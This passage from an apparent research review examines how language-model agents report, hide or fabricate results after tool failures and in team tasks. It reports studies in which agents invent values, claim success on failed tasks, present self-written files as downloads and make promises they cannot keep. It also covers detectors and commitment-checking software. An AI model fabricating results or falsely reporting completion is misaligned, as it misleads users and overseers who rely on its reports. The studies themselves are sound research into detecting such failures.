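Most false reports in ordinary tool use seem to arise more simply, when a tool fails and the agent states an answer anyway. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. They set up a tool failure in each of 2,100 runs, though in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have failed. Depending on the model, between 6 and 26 percent of all runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. One agent reported a total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows.

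The kind of failure mattered more than the model:

| What the tool did | Correct | False answer | Honest report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Denied permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

An agent that adds up half the rows, believing it has them all, makes an honest mistake, which Smith and Cohen allow. Pynadath and Tambe's stricter rule would exclude it. The false answers after a denial are harder to excuse because the agent had seen an error message, though some may come from a workaround that went wrong. Kaynar and colleagues reduced false answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent by adding a second, stronger model and code that compared the agent's answer with what its tools returned.

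*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. When it did, the agents reported the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state the agent could report cut the rate by about a factor of ten. An agent that wanted to hide failures would have the same motive with or without the signal, so the fabrications look like guesses. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the agents believed their guesses, as sincerity would require.

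### Reporting failure to a partner

Under joint intentions theory, a member that discovers the goal is impossible must tell the others. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents with broken tools, missing files and requests they could only partly fulfil. Agents of every kind sometimes hid failures or claimed to have done things they hadn't. Several models couldn't download a file, so they wrote one themselves and presented it as the download, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

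Agents that fail a task often report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps whose databases record what an agent did. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8 percent of failures came with a false signal of success. Language models asked to spot these cases scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a detector that used the agent's sequence of calls to the apps scored 0.95. So a partner can often catch a false report if it has access to the agent's actions, but not if it receives only the word "completed".

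Partners usually have no such access in Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*. Two coding agents each add a feature to the same program, working on separate copies and exchanging messages. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to overlapping code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25 percent of the 652 tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both parts. Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

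- In 42 percent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner weren't carrying it out.
- In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made promises its partner couldn't check.
- In 26 percent, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, for instance because a question went unanswered.

In one run described by Khatua and colleagues, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines, then reported the work as complete. Its partner relied on that report, but the check was missing after the two copies were merged. It isn't clear from their account whether the agent knew its report was false.

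In the largest category of failures, the hearer is at fault. To derive a team's mutual beliefs, Smith and Cohen assume that a hearer draws the right conclusions from what it is told, and these agents often didn't. Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that models learn in training to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a partner whose files they can't see. The models are from 2025, so the success rates are probably out of date, but the same kinds of failure appear in the 2026 studies.

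An agent also has to be running to report anything. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that won't run again until the user writes. They sent 293 requests for later action to models given different tools. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9 percent of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also the judge and so graded its own responses, did so in 4.4 percent.

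Stating the facts about the system in the prompt cut the small models' failures nearly in half when the request was impossible. It made no difference when the model only had to call an available scheduling tool. All five models sometimes promised a reminder without calling the tool. If the program stops, a persistent goal and the duty to report can last until tomorrow only if something outside the model, such as a scheduler, stores them and restarts the program.

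### Agreement about what messages mean

Smith and colleagues assumed that agents share an ontology, so that "delivered" means the same thing to each of them. With older agent languages, designers had to fix the ontology in advance. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) reports that agents built from language models instead write to each other in ordinary language, which is more flexible and needs no agreed list of terms. But then nothing guarantees that two agents understand a term the same way.

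In CooperBench, messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4 percent of runs had conflicting edits, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. Yet being able to send messages didn't significantly raise the success rate, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. In one case two agents formed a mutual belief about exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, and the combined program failed. Writing the goal down wouldn't necessarily have helped. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out that people and agents can interpret the same written goal differently, and that the goal can go out of date.

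### Can a language model assert anything?

Some philosophers would say that these agents are neither sincere nor insincere, because a language model can't make assertions. A familiar argument, going back to Bernard Williams, is that asserting involves deciding whether what one says will match one's beliefs, and it is doubtful that models decide or believe. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks this settles too little, because a defender can call the model's output "quasi-assertion" and say that people learn from it as they do from assertion.

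Almotahari's own argument is about respect. Asserting, in the sense that interests Almotahari, means using an ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the hearer, a disposition to give the hearer's conversational goal proper weight and act accordingly. In a joint activity, this respect has to be mutual, or one party is taking advantage of the other. You owe a person an apology if you walk away while they are answering your question, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no discursive respect for you and therefore can't assert.

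On the other side, Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, if passengers learn the same thing from it in the same way. Almotahari replies that passengers learn it in a different way. People can also learn the time from a clock or of danger from a monkey's call, but neither the clock nor the monkey vouches for the truth of what they learn.

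Almotahari's argument is weakest where it moves from what we owe a model to what the model is disposed to do. Discursive respect is defined as a disposition to weigh a goal and act on it, and a system might have that disposition even if it cannot be wronged. Almotahari rules this out by requiring that anything equivalent to respect also create an obligation to return it, and suggests that this may depend on being vulnerable to a certain kind of harm. Someone who thinks models can assert has no reason to grant that requirement.

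Smith and Cohen's definition of an assertion requires beliefs and goals, in a sense weak enough to apply to a robot that fetches beer. It doesn't mention moral standing, so Almotahari could be right about human assertion without affecting their theorems. The older doubt about whether language models have beliefs is more serious for their theory, because a sincere message has to match the sender's beliefs. A shop could still rely on the agent's report as it relies on a clock, to the extent that the agent has been right before.

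### Explicit commitments between language-model agents

Recent systems have borrowed from the literature on teamwork, mostly by making commitments checkable. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, name joint intentions, SharedPlans and STEAM among the accounts they build on. Their agents work in pairs in the game Minecraft, and each knows something the other needs. For example, A sees an order for a crafting table, while B sees which of them has to make it. Instead of discussing this, A sends a proposal that lists its own steps and the steps it wants B to take. If the two agents' steps fit together, two commitments result:

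C(A, B, ⊤, H) and C(B, A, H, T)

A owes B the handoff H unconditionally, since ⊤ is always true. Once H has happened, B owes A the final result T. The system checks the agents' inventories to see whether B has received the planks, so B doesn't have to take A's word for it. It checks separately whether the original task succeeded, because two agents can keep their commitments and still have divided the work wrongly.

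Small models trained for the purpose succeeded at tasks as often with these proposals as with free-form messages, and their median time to reach a commitment was 68.2 percent shorter. Much of the saving came from brevity, since the same fields in a longer format took nearly as long as free-form messages. Committing to several steps at a time improved results on new types of task from 91.3 to 98.1 percent. The commitments are closer to Singh's than to a joint persistent goal, because they specify what each agent owes the other rather than what it believes or wants.

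Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, found a large gain over free-form messages. Three coding agents build parts of one program, and each records the interface its part will offer, such as the names of its functions and the inputs they take. The surrounding software compares the finished code with this record and rejects any mismatch it can prove. If an agent revises its interface, the software notifies the agents that depend on that interface and doesn't let them finish until they have read the new version. The software thus serves the purpose of the duty to inform without relying on any agent to have the goal of informing the others.

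Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, teams that used software to record and check their commitments passed 52.1 percent of the tests. That is 28.2 percent more than teams that used free-form messages, which did worse than a single agent (47.1 percent). The teams with recorded commitments also shared findings through the software, so the improvement can't be attributed to the commitments alone. For one model and benchmark examined more closely, the software caught at least one broken commitment in 54 percent of tasks. It checks the form of the code without running it, so a function with the right name and inputs passes even if it returns the wrong answer.
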